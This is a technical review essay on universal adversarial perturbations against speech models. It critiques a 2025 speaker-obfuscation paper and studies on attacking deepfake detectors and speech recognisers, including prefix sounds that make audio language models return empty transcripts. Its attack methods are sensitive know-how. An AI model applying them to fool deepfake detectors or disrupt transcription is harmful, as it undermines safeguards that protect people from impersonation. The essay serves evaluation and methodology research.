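Karimov and colleagues then compared their perturbation with the older one at 3, 5, 7, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 seconds. Fooling rates were highest on short clips. On longer clips, the rates fell by about 2 percentage points for their own perturbation and by more than 4 for the older one.

The 2025 paper's perturbation did best at all eight durations, so a test at any one of them would have found the same winner. Its lead was roughly 2 points larger on long clips than on short ones, so a single-length test would have misjudged the lead at other lengths. The 3-second result was also within a few points of the 30-second one. Duration mattered far more when Lu and colleagues added their 4-second perturbation to speech for RNN-T.

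The curves are weak evidence of overfitting. A perturbation overfitted to one duration should do best near that duration and worse on shorter or longer clips. Both perturbations did best on the shortest clips. This looks more like a general effect of duration than overfitting, unless Hanina and colleagues trained on clips of about 3 seconds.

The small fall in fooling rate also casts doubt on the claim that the older perturbation fails to adapt because it does not repeat. If it had covered only the first few seconds of a 30-second clip, dilution should have lowered the rate by much more than about 4 points. Either the perturbation was long enough to cover most of the clip, or Karimov and colleagues repeated it for this test. They do not say which, or whether they retrained it on their own data.

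If all speakers have the same gap, the simple model of steadiness and dilution predicts that an attack this successful will succeed more often on longer audio. But a mixture of easy and hard speakers can produce the slight fall that was observed. Suppose the perturbation always fools the speaker recognition model on 60% of speakers, and on the other 40% behaves like the weak attack in the simple model, whose success falls from 43% to 29%. The overall rate then falls from 77% at 3 seconds to 72% at 30 seconds.

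Karimov and colleagues compared embeddings for 75 test speakers, using five clips of each speaker for enrolment and 20 for evaluation. The perturbation generally lowered the similarity to the original voice, but some clips were resistant. They do not report whether these clips belonged to particular speakers.

The same comparison revealed a weakness in the privacy protection. Two perturbed clips of one speaker still had very similar embeddings. An eavesdropper might therefore fail to match a perturbed recording to a stored voice but still recognize that two perturbed recordings came from the same person.

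### What else could have shaped the curves

Karimov and colleagues do not explain how they obtained their longest clips, which last 25 and 30 seconds. They might have selected naturally long recordings, joined several recordings of one speaker, or repeated shorter ones. If they repeated 10-second recordings to make 30-second clips, the model received almost the same evidence about the voice at both durations, and that alone would have kept the fooling rate nearly level. Their description of the method adds to the uncertainty because they list repeat padding as part of the evaluation procedure and say that they padded each clip to 20 seconds, but they left short clips unpadded in the main comparison.

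The fooling rate itself has two definitions in the paper. In the mathematical set-up, the attack succeeds if it changes the model's answer. In the description of the experiments, it succeeds if the answer after the attack is wrong. These differ whenever the model makes mistakes without an attack, and they can even give opposite trends. Take 100 clips at each of two durations, and assume that clips the model already gets wrong keep the same wrong answer:

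| | 3 s | 30 s |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before the attack | 12 | 2 |
| Newly wrong because of the attack | 60 | 66 |
| Fooling rate, answer changed | 60% | 66% |
| Fooling rate, answer wrong | 72% | 68% |

With these invented numbers, success rises with duration if we count changed answers but falls if we count wrong ones. Real speaker models also make more errors on short clips, and Karimov and colleagues do not report the error rate on clean audio at any duration. If they counted wrong answers, some of the fall in their curves comes from mistakes that ECAPA-TDNN would have made without the attack.

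Clean errors could also explain part of the difference between the two curves. They add more to the fooling rate of a weak attack, because a strong attack would have fooled the model on most of those clips anyway. Suppose that, at every duration, one attack fools the model on 75% of the clips it would otherwise get right and another on 67%, and that the clean error rate is 8 points higher at 3 seconds than at 30. The share of wrong answers then falls between 3 and 30 seconds by 2.0 points for the stronger attack and 2.6 for the weaker one, even though duration has no effect on either. This effect alone would not produce a fall of more than 4 points, but it would make the older perturbation look more sensitive to duration than it is.

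Chance may also contribute, and Karimov and colleagues give no error bars. If the 10,000 clips were independent, a fooling rate of 75.7% would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.8 points either way. But clips of the same person are not independent. If the clips came from the same 75 speakers as the embedding comparison, there were about 133 per speaker, and even a modest correlation of 0.05 between clips of one speaker would widen the margin to about 2.3 points. That is still too small to explain the 7.8-point gap in the main comparison.

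A fall of 2 points is harder to judge. If Karimov and colleagues cut the same recordings to each duration, much of the chance variation cancels out between durations, and a 2-point fall could be well established. If they used different recordings at different durations, the fall could be noise. They also tested only one trained perturbation of each kind, and a second training run might have given a somewhat different curve.

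Even if the difference in slope is real, its cause is unclear. The two attacks differ in their loss function and, according to Karimov and colleagues, in the length of the perturbation and the training clips. They report no second perturbation trained on, say, 3-second clips with everything else unchanged, which they would need to attribute the difference to the 20-second clips. They also report no version trained with zero padding, which they would need to attribute it to repeat padding.

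The 2025 test did not include random noise as a control. Li and colleagues did include one, and pointed out that loud enough noise also produces a high success rate in an untargeted attack. At an SNR of about 19 dB, ordinary noise might account for some of the 75.7%, and perhaps more on short clips.

All these results come from one victim model, which Karimov and colleagues also used to train their perturbation. They name poor transfer between speaker models as a drawback of earlier attacks, but did not test whether their own perturbation transfers. The duration curve could differ for a model that pools frames differently or for a system with more enrolled speakers. They do not state how many speakers were enrolled in the main test.

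### The theorem and the spectrum of a tiled signal

Karimov and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why one short, tiled perturbation can fool the model on many recordings. It assumes that, for most recordings, the boundary between speakers is strongly curved in the same few directions, and that tiled perturbations push the embedding largely in those directions. It then concludes that some perturbation of size at most ε fools the model with probability

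P ≥ 1 − β − exp(−mκ²ε² / 2σ²)

Here β is a chosen tolerance, m is the number of shared directions, κ is the minimum curvature, and σ² limits how much the perturbation's effect varies between recordings. The formula does not include the recording's duration, which could matter only through m, κ and σ. Karimov and colleagues do not estimate these three values for ECAPA-TDNN. They write that their results support the guarantee, but without the values the formula does not predict a specific fooling rate.

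One step of the proof is wrong, which matters for anyone who tiles a perturbation. The step uses the discrete Fourier transform, which splits a signal of L samples into waves that complete k = 0, 1, 2, … cycles over the whole signal. Karimov and colleagues state that if a tile of l samples is repeated over a recording at least twice as long, the result has no energy at any k above l/2, and they conclude that tiled perturbations contain only low frequencies.

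A tile of two samples is enough to disprove this. Repeat (1, −1) until there are 8 samples:

1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1

With l = 2, all the energy should be at k = 0 or 1. But the signal changes sign at every sample, so all its energy is at k = 4, the highest frequency that 8 samples can represent.

The mistake seems to come from confusing cycles per tile with cycles per recording. A tile of l samples can hold a wave of up to l/2 cycles. A recording of L samples contains L/l copies of the tile, so it can hold up to (l/2) × (L/l) = L/2 cycles, the top of the frequency range.

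What tiling does is limit the perturbation to evenly spaced frequencies. A sound that repeats every 0.2 seconds can contain only waves that fit a whole number of cycles into 0.2 seconds, so its frequencies are 0, 5, 10, 15 Hz and so on. At 16,000 samples a second they continue up to 8,000 Hz, the highest frequency such a recording can represent. That makes 1,601 possible frequencies, and the tile can put energy into any of them. (If the last copy is cut short, each of these spectral lines blurs slightly.)

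If the claim in the proof were true, the perturbation for a 20-second clip would have no energy above 80 Hz, which is lower than the pitch of most voices. For a 30-second clip, the limit would drop to about 53 Hz, even though repeating the same sound for longer does not remove its higher frequencies.

Karimov and colleagues say their perturbation is hard to notice because it consists mainly of low frequencies, and they cite its high SNR as a sign of this. But SNR does not depend on which frequencies carry the power. If the perturbation does consist mainly of low frequencies, the new loss is the more likely reason. A wave of a given height rises and changes sign more often at a higher frequency, so the loss penalises it more. They do not plot the trained perturbation's spectrum, which would show whether low frequencies dominate.

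The proof has another gap. It starts from a point on the boundary between two speakers and claims that a small enough step from there changes the model's answer. The permitted step size depends on the point's distance from the boundary, which is zero, so the proof covers only a step of size zero. The measured fooling rates do not depend on the theorem, so these gaps do not affect them, but the theorem gives no reason to expect a tiled perturbation to work equally well at every duration.

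### What was new

The technique of repeating a short perturbation to fit any utterance was at least five years old by May 2025. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2020) repeated a one-second perturbation in *Real-time, Universal, and Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Speaker Recognition Systems*. Li and colleagues repeated a 3,200-sample perturbation, the same length that Karimov and colleagues chose.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues had already used repeat padding to train a universal perturbation in *Attack on practical speaker verification system using universal adversarial perturbations* (2021), although Karimov and colleagues believed that nobody had. Zhang's team repeated both the perturbation and every training clip until they matched the length of the longest clip. But their perturbation was universal only in that it let one particular impostor pass as one particular target whatever the impostor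 said, and they trained it on 15 recordings of that impostor. Using repeat padding to train a perturbation for unseen speakers may therefore still have been new.

Lu and colleagues and Guo and colleagues had already measured how attack success varied with duration in speech recognition. The 2025 paper's new contributions were its loss function and its comparison of two universal perturbations against speaker identification at eight durations. Earlier researchers in speaker recognition were more careful to report how well their models performed without an attack. Li and colleagues reported error rates of 1.52% and 0.30% on their two datasets, and Xie, Shi and colleagues reported that their model correctly identified 92.8% of test utterances.

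The preprint has only one version, dated 26 May 2025, and the paper then appeared at the Interspeech 2025 conference. The conference abstract replaces the preprint's term "anonymization" with speaker "obfuscation". The new term fits the results better because perturbed recordings of the same person still resemble one another. The claim of uniformly high performance across audio lengths is still in the abstract, and the claim about repeat padding also appears on the project's code page. No independent replication or published reply appears to exist as of December 2026.

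## Cutting, padding and repeating clips without distorting the result

To test an attack at several durations, researchers usually cut long recordings or lengthen short ones. Either step can change the attack's success rate for reasons unrelated to duration. For example, cutting may remove the silence at the start of a recording, and padding may add a long stretch where no speech overlaps the perturbation. Most of the evidence of this comes from synthetic-speech detection, where fixed input windows are common.

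### Leaving recordings at their natural length

Models that pool over frames can take recordings of any length without cutting or padding. *Frame-level Temporal Difference Learning for Partial Deepfake Speech Detection* (2025) argues for this approach because trimming may remove the fake part of a partly fake recording. The paper's detector divides each recording's frames into a fixed number of groups and averages within each group.

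Naturally short recordings differ from long ones in more than duration, so the choice of recordings matters. Software can also add padding without the tester noticing. Graphics processors handle clips in batches, and standard code pads the shorter clips in a batch with zeros. A clip's score may then depend on which other clips are in its batch. In *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, Elabid and Arar (2026) avoided this by passing one file at a time through WavLM Base, a general-purpose speech model whose features they used to detect synthetic speech.

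### Where to cut a long recording

Cutting one recording to several durations keeps the speaker, microphone and room the same, but the tester still has to decide which part to keep. *BreathNet* (2026), which presents a synthetic-speech detector, describes taking the first n seconds as standard practice. But many recordings start with silence, and the amount can differ between genuine and synthetic speech. In the ASVspoof 2019 evaluation set, Elabid and Arar found a median of 0.77 seconds of leading silence in genuine recordings and 0.05 seconds in synthetic ones. The first second of a typical genuine recording would therefore contain about a quarter of a second of speech, compared with almost a full second for a typical synthetic one.

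Detectors can learn to treat silence as a sign of genuine speech. Elabid and Arar trained a simple classifier on the durations of silence alone, and it reached an equal error rate (EER) of 18.8%. They also trimmed the silence from test clips but not from training clips, which raised the EER of one of their detectors from 1.48% to 7.75%. Cropping out silence can therefore cause errors even without an adversarial perturbation.

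A crop from the middle avoids the edges of a long recording, but it helps little when the recording is barely longer than the crop. In the central 4 seconds of the same genuine recordings, the median leading silence was still 0.72 seconds. A crop from the end has the same problem with trailing silence. Random crops are not biased towards any part of the recording, but they add chance variation. The tester should save the starting points so the clean and attacked versions of a clip contain the same words.

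The position of the cut can also affect whether the perturbation works. *Universal Fourier Attack for Time Series* (2022) tested a repeating perturbation on short spoken commands at an SNR of 10 dB. A version always trained from the same starting point succeeded on 35% of commands when tested from that point, and on fewer than 15% at every other shift. A version trained with random shifts succeeded on about 30% to 37% at every shift. If a tester perturbs a whole recording and then keeps only the middle, an attack trained from a single starting point may fail because of the shift, even if the duration makes no difference.

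### Padding with silence

Zero padding turns a 3-second clip into a 20-second one by adding 17 seconds of digital silence, which makes up 85% of the result. If the perturbation covers the whole padded clip, it is the only sound the model receives during those 17 seconds. An attack that succeeds under these conditions might do much worse against 20 seconds of speech, so Karimov and colleagues repeated their short training clips instead.

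Zero padding changes what a model computes even when there is no attack. A model that uses statistics pooling, for example, takes the mean and standard deviation across frames. If a clip has two frames with the values 1 and 3, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1. If padding adds two frames with the value 0, the mean falls to 1 and the standard deviation rises to 1.22, although the speech is the same.

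Software can mark the padded frames, usually with an attention mask, so that the model ignores them, but this does not always work. The first layer of WavLM Base normalises each channel over the whole clip by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The mask takes effect only in later layers, so the padding has already altered the speech frames. For example, if a channel has the values 2 and 4 for a two-frame clip, normalising gives −1 and 1. With two zeros added at the end, the mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 1.66, so the same two frames become 0.30 and 1.51.

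Elabid and Arar padded 500 random files from the training set to 4 seconds. This changed the features in the fourth layer by 31% of their average magnitude, or by 15% with an attention mask. The change grew with the amount of padding. When they trimmed the silence from files before padding them, the change without a mask was about 20% for less than 1 second of padding and 94% for more than 3 seconds.

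These changes had little effect on accuracy, as long as the classifier trained on clips with the same kind of padding. For one detector, padding lowered the equal error rate (EER) on ASVspoof 2019 from 1.48% to 1.23%, but raised it from 18.26% to 18.92% on In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake recordings of public figures. The type of padding had a much larger effect in *Explainable-by-Design Audio Deepfake Detection via Wiener-Hopf Linear Prediction* (2026). A detector that padded its feature matrices with zeros had an average EER of 8.05% over three datasets, while the same network averaged 3.16% with mirror-image padding.

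Silence of a kind absent from a detector's training data can do far more harm. In *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) put 4 seconds of zeros in front of synthetic clips from ASVspoof 2019, without any adversarial perturbation. For a detector trained on that dataset with its silences unmodified, the detection cost, a weighted sum of the two kinds of error at a fixed threshold, rose 65-fold, from 0.004 to about 0.26. A second detector, whose training included clips with the silence trimmed, did no better than the first with the added silence. Its detection cost reached about 0.30, but it looked much more robust because this was an increase of only half from its starting value of 0.203.

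It also matters whether a tester inserts silence before or after cutting a clip to length. The detectors that Rubio and colleagues trained take 64,600 samples, and 4 seconds of zeros fill 64,000 of them. If the tester adds the silence first and then keeps the first 64,600 samples, less than 0.04 seconds of the original recording remains. Rubio and colleagues do not say which step they did first.

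Speech recognisers also differ in how well they tolerate silence. Lu and colleagues placed 4 seconds of silence before each utterance as a baseline for their attack. On the easier LibriSpeech test set, the WER of LAS rose from 4.9% to 11.9% and that of RNN-T from 2.6% to 4.5%. The WER of a third recogniser, which used CTC (a method that predicts characters frame by frame), stayed at 3.6%. Without this baseline, Lu and colleagues might have attributed some of the errors caused by silence to the perturbation.

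Silence is also common in real recordings, so a tester may want to include it on purpose. *PadAug* (Huang, 2025) built speaker-verification test sets from 3-second clips by adding one second of silence at each end, and then another second in the middle. The three versions last 3, 5 and 6 seconds but contain the same speech. Running an attack on all three would show how much of any effect of length comes from silence alone.

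### Repeating the clip

Repeat padding lengthens a clip without adding silence, but it also adds no new evidence about the speaker. If the frames (1, 3) become (1, 3, 1, 3), the mean is still 2 and the standard deviation is still 1. A speaker model that pooled frames using only these two statistics would produce the same embedding for both clips.

Repeating a clip to make it longer can hide an effect of duration. In the simple model of steadiness and dilution, the weak attack's success rate fell from 43% at 3 seconds to 29% at 30 seconds. Ten copies of a 3-second clip contain the same chance errors ten times, so averaging does not reduce them. The weak attack would still succeed on 43% of these 30-second clips, and the tester would wrongly conclude that duration makes no difference.

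Real networks respond to repetition because they combine neighbouring frames, and the join between two copies creates a sound that was not in the recording. *Split and Conquer Partial Deepfake Speech* (2026) lengthened short segments to fixed lengths of 1 to 4 seconds by reflection, which adds the same audio played backwards. Its detectors became more accurate on the evaluation set as the input got longer, although the segments contained the same speech. The paper suggests this happened because the underlying speech models had trained on longer recordings and because the detector benefits from receiving the same evidence several times. So if an attack works less well on repeated clips than on short ones, the cause could be that the model performs better at the longer input length.

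Repeat padding is still the better choice when a model requires a fixed length and the attack covers the whole input, because the entire perturbation then overlaps with speech. But the results should give both the original and padded lengths, such as "3 seconds of speech, repeated to 20 seconds".

### Averaging scores over several crops

A detector with a fixed window can take several crops from a long recording and average their scores. Yin and Zhao averaged five crops, and Li, Li and Hong (2025), in *Continual Audio Deepfake Detection via Universal Adversarial Perturbation*, averaged three 4-second crops. If the recording is only slightly longer than the window, the crops are nearly the same. For example, five evenly spaced 4-second crops of a 5-second recording all contain its middle 3 seconds.

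When a detector averages its scores over several crops of a recording, an attack has to raise the average enough to change the detector's decision. Suppose the detector gives positive scores to genuine speech and negative ones to synthetic speech, and a synthetic recording scores −2 on each of five crops. If an attack raises three of the scores to 1, the average is −0.2 and the detector still labels the recording synthetic, but a test that used only one of those three crops would count the attack as a success. An attack can still succeed by changing only one crop if it changes that score enough. If it raises one score to 9 and leaves the other four at −2, the average is 0.2 and the recording passes as genuine.

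It is unclear how much averaging helps, even on recordings without an attack. *UZH-CL at ArA-DF 2026* (Farhadipour, Vukovic and Motlicek, 2026) describes an entry to a challenge on detecting synthetic Arabic speech. The team averaged overlapping 4.04-second windows on the track for unfamiliar dialects and used one central 4-second crop on the track for noise and other distortions. They write that averaging clean and distorted segments made the detector worse on the second track, but they do not publish error rates for both methods on the same track. Yin and Zhao also do not report how their detector performs without the five crops.

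If the system under attack averages its scores across crops, the test should do the same and count one success or failure per recording. Averaging the success rates of separate crops instead measures how often the attack would fool a system that uses only one crop. An attack that fools the detector on two of three crops has a 67% success rate by that measure, but counts as either a success or a failure when the scores are averaged.

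### Adding the perturbation before or after the padding

Whether the clip is perturbed before or after padding determines how much of the input the attacker controls. The table shows the possibilities for a 3-second clip and a model that needs 20 seconds of audio.

| Order | What the model receives | Samples the attacker can set |
|---|---|---|
| Perturb, then zero-pad | 3 s of perturbed speech, 17 s of clean silence | 48,000 |
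| Zero-pad, then perturb | 3 s of perturbed speech, 17 s of perturbation alone | 320,000 |
| Perturb, then repeat | The same 3 s of perturbed speech, over and over | 48,000 |
| Repeat, then perturb | Repeated speech under a perturbation that can vary | 320,000 |

Whether to perturb a clip before or after padding it depends on who does the padding. If an attacker sends a doctored 3-second voice message and the receiving system pads it, the tester should perturb first, because doing it afterwards would give the attacker control over padding that the system adds. If the attacker plays a sound into a live call that also contains pauses, the perturbation should cover the silence too.

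Adding a tiled perturbation before or after repeating a clip gives the same result when a whole number of tiles fits into the clip. A 0.2-second tile fits exactly 15 times into a 3-second clip, so every copy of the clip gets the same perturbation in either order. The tile fits 15.5 times into a 3.1-second clip, so if the tester repeats the clip first, the second copy of the speech starts halfway through a tile. This could make the attack stronger or weaker, even though the speech and the tile are unchanged.

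An attacker may also add silence while building the perturbation, without perturbing the silence. *Towards Resistant Audio Adversarial Examples* (2020) added 320 samples of silence, split in varying amounts before and after the speech, and updated the perturbation only on the speech. This shifted the speech relative to the recogniser's frames, which made the attack less dependent on exact alignment.

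### The 2022 sliding-attack study

To study an attacker who does not know the detector's input length, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *SA*, trained synthetic-speech detectors with windows of 40,000, 48,000, 56,000, 64,600 and 72,600 samples, or 2.5 to 4.5 seconds. At each length they trained a RawNet, which takes the waveform, and an LCNN, which takes features describing the energy at different frequencies. Each detector classified at least 97.8% of the test clips correctly. Judging by the numbers of clips, the training and test data were the training and development sets of ASVspoof 2019. This made the test easy, because both sets use the same six synthesis methods.

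Deng and colleagues altered synthetic clips, each 56,000 samples long, to make a detector accept them as genuine. For detectors with shorter windows, they tested crops from the start, middle and end of each altered clip and averaged the three success rates. For detectors with longer windows, they extended the altered clip by appending a copy of its start. In both cases, they added the perturbation before changing the clip's length. They don't report results for each crop, so we can't tell whether the attack worked better on the start, where the perturbation's timing was unchanged.

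Projected gradient descent, one of the attacks tested, changes the clip in many small steps, each chosen to increase the detector's error. It succeeded on 92.9% of clips against the 56,000-sample RawNet it was built on, and on 100% against the corresponding LCNN. The table shows how often the altered clips also fooled other detectors of the same type.

| Detector | 40,000 | 48,000 | 56,000 | 64,600 | 72,600 |
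|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet | 0.1% | 4.8% | 35.8% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| LCNN | 47.8% | 75.3% | 99.9% | 51.3% | 69.6% |

The attack almost never fooled RawNets with other input lengths, but it fooled LCNNs with other input lengths about half to three quarters of the time. The 35.8% comes from a checkpoint of the 56,000-sample RawNet that Deng and colleagues saved at another point in its training. The 99.9% for the LCNN in the 56,000 column may not measure transfer, because they do not mark that model as a separate checkpoint.

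Deng and colleagues developed the sliding attack to work across input lengths. It uses three detectors, with windows of 40,000, 56,000 and 72,600 samples. At each step, the attacker takes short windows from several positions in the clip, and long windows from several copies of the clip joined end to end. The attacker feeds each window to the detector with the matching input length, adds up the gradients and updates the perturbation, so that each sample gets feedback from several positions. Deng and colleagues also added copies of each window with a little random noise, to keep the perturbation from fitting the three detectors too closely.

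The strongest version used eight window positions and five noisy copies. Its success rate averaged 53.1% over five RawNets, compared with 27.6% for an attack built with the same three detectors but without windows or noise. Deng and colleagues describe this as a 192% improvement, but it is a 92% increase, since the new rate is 1.92 times the old one. Three of the five RawNets were checkpoints of the detectors used to build the attack. Only the other two, which take 48,000 and 64,600 samples, had input lengths that the attacker had not used.

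| Version of the attack | SNR, RawNet | 48,000 | 64,600 | SNR, LCNN | 48,000 | 64,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No windows, no noisy copies | 21.7 dB | 21.9% | 13.1% | 28.7 dB | 73.1% | 54.8% |
| 5 windows | 20.9 dB | 33.0% | 23.2% | 26.8 dB | 83.5% | 51.7% |
| 3 noisy copies | 20.4 dB | 36.9% | 35.1% | 22.8 dB | 74.8% | 69.7% |
| 5 windows, 3 noisy copies | 20.4 dB | 44.9% | 44.7% | 22.7 dB | 83.3% | 61.7% |
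| 8 windows, 5 noisy copies | 18.9 dB | 47.3% | 45.9% | 22.6 dB | 86.9% | 71.2% |

The strongest version also used a louder perturbation, which could explain part of its advantage. Against RawNet, its SNR was 2.8 dB lower than that of the attack without windows or noise. The true difference may be larger, because the formula Deng and colleagues print takes the square roots of the speech and perturbation powers before the logarithm, which halves the usual decibel figure. If their code followed the formula, the difference was 5.6 dB by the usual definition, and the perturbation had 3.6 times as much power instead of 1.9 times.

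Comparing two versions with almost the same SNR is a fairer test of the windows. Both used three noisy copies, and one added five windows. Against the RawNets, the windows raised success by 8.0 points at 48,000 samples and 9.6 points at 64,600. Against the LCNNs, they raised it by 8.5 points at 48,000 samples but lowered it by 8.0 points at 64,600. The windows therefore seem to help, though not at every length. They also take far more computation. In the published algorithm, each step with five windows and three noisy copies needs 44 gradient calculations.

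The sliding attack also transferred to the other type of detector. When built on three RawNets, it fooled LCNNs of different input lengths between 20.1% and 58.6% of the time. This makes it less likely that the near-zero rates in the first table reflect a general limit on attacks across input lengths.

### Input length or a different model?

Deng and colleagues conclude that cutting and repeating the clips caused the poor transfer. But they trained a separate detector for each length, so every comparison across lengths also compares different models. Switching to another checkpoint from the same training run cut the success rate from 92.9% to 35.8% with no change in length. A RawNet trained separately on clips of 56,000 samples might have resisted the attack as well as those trained on other lengths. They did not test such a model, so it is unclear how much of the fall from 35.8% to between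 0.1% and 4.8% comes from length.

The LCNN results also suggest that something besides length matters. The attack fooled the 72,600-sample LCNN more often than the 64,600-sample one (69.6% against 51.3%), although the larger window is further from 56,000 samples and needs a longer repeated section. Differences between individual models are a plausible reason. However, the RawNet rates fall steadily as the window gets further from 56,000 samples in either direction, which is consistent with an effect of length.

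Deng and colleagues also compared the gradients from four places where the same stretch of audio appeared in the inputs to three RawNets. Each gradient had the same sign as the sum of all four at more than 60% of the samples. Since random signs would agree half the time, they took this to mean that detectors with different input lengths have similar gradients.

But each gradient is part of the sum, which makes agreement more likely. For four unrelated gradients that follow a bell curve and have the same average size, the correlation between each one and their sum is 1/√4 = 0.5. The expected agreement in sign is then

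1/2 + arcsin(0.5) / π = 2/3

so about 67% agreement would be normal even if the four gradients had nothing in common. To show similarity, they would need to compare the gradients with one another.

### How detectors set input length in 2025 and 2026

Windows of about 4 seconds are still common. In ASVspoof 5, described by Wang and colleagues, both baseline detectors for the stand-alone detection track take 64,000 samples, or about 4 seconds. *Audio Deepfake Detection at the First Greeting* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) states that most existing methods assume 3 to 4 seconds. Researchers agree less on how to handle clips of other lengths.

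| Source | Window | Shorter clips | Longer clips in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BreathNet* | 1 to 6 s | Repeated | First part only |
| Li, Li and Hong | 4 s | Padded with zeros | Three crops, scores averaged |
| Yin and Zhao | 4 s | Repeated | Five crops, scores averaged |
| Farhadipour and colleagues | About 4 s | Padded, method not given | Overlapping windows or one central crop |
| Elabid and Arar | Up to 4 s | Left as they are | One central crop |

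If an attack scored 60% against one of these detectors and 40% against another, the difference could come partly from how the clips were prepared. For example, a perturbation in the first second of a 30-second recording would reach BreathNet but not Elabid and Arar's detector, which would use only seconds 13 to 17.

Researchers have often tested detectors on unattacked audio of different durations, and they have done so in two ways. Shi and colleagues trained a separate model for each duration. AASIST's average EER fell from 5.88% with half a second of audio to 0.99% with 2 seconds, and RawNet2's fell from 21.38% to 1.70%. *BreathNet* also reports that 1-second clips are too short for reliable detection and that clips of 4 and 6 seconds give better results. *LENS-DF* (2025) instead kept one model, trained on 4-second segments, and shortened the test audio, which made the model worse at locating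 the fake parts of a recording.

Both designs have a weakness for testing attacks. Training a separate model for each duration, as in the sliding-attack study, changes the model along with the duration. A model trained at only one duration may be easier to fool on shorter clips because they are unlike its training data. *Improving Short Utterance Anti-Spoofing with AASIST2* (2023) describes a compromise in which one model is trained on chunks of varying size. This improved detection on short utterances.

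Studies of attacks on audio deepfake detectors have mostly looked at variables other than clip length. *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Audio DeepFake Detection* (2022) tested whether attacks transfer between different types of detector, and treated standardizing the duration of clips as an established step in preparing the data. *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025) compared many attacks at several strengths, with limits from 0.001 to 0.2 for one of them.

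No study published since 2022 appears to have separated the effect of input length from the effect of changing the model. A detector trained on chunks of varying size would allow this. The tester could alter a 3.5-second clip once, then give the detector 2.5 seconds of it, the whole clip, and the clip repeated to 4.5 seconds. Since the detector's weights would stay the same, any change in the attack's success would come from the cutting and repeating. Testing several detectors trained separately on 3.5-second clips would then show how much success varies between models when the length is constant.

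## Applying a perturbation to any length and keeping its strength comparable

A universal perturbation has a fixed length but has to work on recordings of different lengths. An attacker can repeat it to cover the recording, play it once before the speech, or use a filter, which can process audio of any length. Each option keeps different properties constant as the recording gets longer. The tester also has to define "equally strong" for 3-second and 30-second recordings, because the usual measures of strength scale differently with duration.

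### Repeating a short perturbation

In 2020, Xie, Shi and colleagues repeated a one-second perturbation and cropped the result to the length of each utterance. For each of 109 speakers, they trained a targeted perturbation to make a speaker model identify everyone else as that speaker. They limited every sample of the perturbation to between −ε and ε. With ε = 0.05, the attack succeeded 99.95% of the time on average. With ε = 0.01, the average was 83.8%, and the rate for the hardest target speaker was 53.3%. These averages cover utterances of all lengths, so they don't show whether duration affected success.

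A tiled perturbation has the same loudness and covers the whole recording at every duration, but the last copy is usually incomplete. A 1.5-second recording gets the first half of a one-second tile twice and the second half once, while a half-second command gets only the first half. This imbalance shrinks as the number of copies grows and almost disappears by 30 seconds. A test that includes short clips should therefore start the tile at several random points, or its results may mix the effect of duration with the effect of which part of the tile each clip received. The problem is much smaller with the 0.2-second tile of the 2025 length-agnostic test.

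In 2020, Li and colleagues compared tiles of 200, 400 and 600 milliseconds by plotting the speaker model's error rate against the SNR. Below 50 dB, the three lengths performed about equally. Above 50 dB, the shorter tiles did better, and above 52 dB the 600-millisecond tile may have done worse than random noise.

The best possible 400- or 600-millisecond tile must be at least as good as the best possible 200-millisecond tile, because two or three copies of the shorter tile make a valid longer one. The longer tiles probably did worse because of training. Li and colleagues gave every length the same number of passes through the data, and suggest that longer tiles are harder to train.

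Li and colleagues' decibel figures are also hard to compare with those from other studies. Their printed SNR formula has the same flaw as the one in the 2022 sliding-attack study, so 50 dB would be 100 dB by the usual definition. A perturbation that weak would have a hundred-thousandth of the speech's amplitude. But they describe the noise at 49.87 dB as noticeable, so their code probably didn't follow the printed formula. The ranking of the three tiles doesn't depend on the formula, but it does depend on the recordings staying the same. They did, because the study varied the length of the perturbation rather than the duration of the speech.

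### Playing a short sound before the speech

Recent attacks on speech recognisers often put a short, fixed sound in front of the speech. Many recognisers generate text one piece at a time, and each piece depends on those before it. If the sound makes the recogniser produce its end-of-transcript marker first, the recogniser stops without transcribing the speech. In principle, this works the same way whether 3 or 25 seconds of speech follow.

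In *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained such sounds to make two audio language models return an empty transcript. The table shows how often this worked on LibriSpeech audiobook clips. Greedy search always takes the most probable next piece of text, while beam search keeps several candidate transcripts, in this case five.

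| Length of the sound | Qwen2-Audio, greedy | Qwen2-Audio, beam | Granite-Speech, greedy | Granite-Speech, beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 s | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 1.6 s | 95.5% | 95.8% | 74.0% | 17.3% |
| 3.2 s | 100% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 46.0% |
| 6.4 s | 100% | 100% | 100% | 81.1% |

Longer sounds worked better, but a longer sound with the same peak also has more total energy, so the table doesn't separate the effect of length from that of energy. With a 3.2-second sound, switching Granite-Speech to beam search cut the success rate by more than half. These results don't show the effect of recording length, because each figure is an average over recordings of all lengths.

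Smaller models can be attacked with a much quieter and somewhat shorter sound. In *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, Wong and Shen (2025) attacked two small versions of Whisper. They started from published settings, a 0.64-second sound with a peak of 0.02, but a peak of about 0.005 and a length of about 0.4 seconds still worked. Of the insertion points they tried in the first second of the recording, the very start worked best. They ran most experiments only once, so small differences between settings could be chance.

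The position of an adversarial sound could matter a great deal in long recordings. A sound at the start of a five-minute call is present only in the first of Whisper's 30-second windows. It might erase the transcript of the first 30 seconds and leave the rest intact, unless the damage carries over to later windows. A test on clips of up to 30 seconds would not show this.

The type of recogniser matters too. Liu and colleagues tested two targeted goals. The first required the transcript to begin with the attacker's phrase but allowed the real speech to follow, and it succeeded 97.6% of the time on average across 13 recognisers. The second required the whole transcript to match the attacker's text, and it succeeded 93.4% of the time on average across the eight recognisers that generate text piece by piece. They don't report the second goal for the other five, which use CTC, and they note that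 CTC's frame-by-frame predictions confine the influence of a short sound to nearby frames. A CTC recogniser would probably go on to transcribe the real speech, so more real words would appear in the transcript as the speech got longer.

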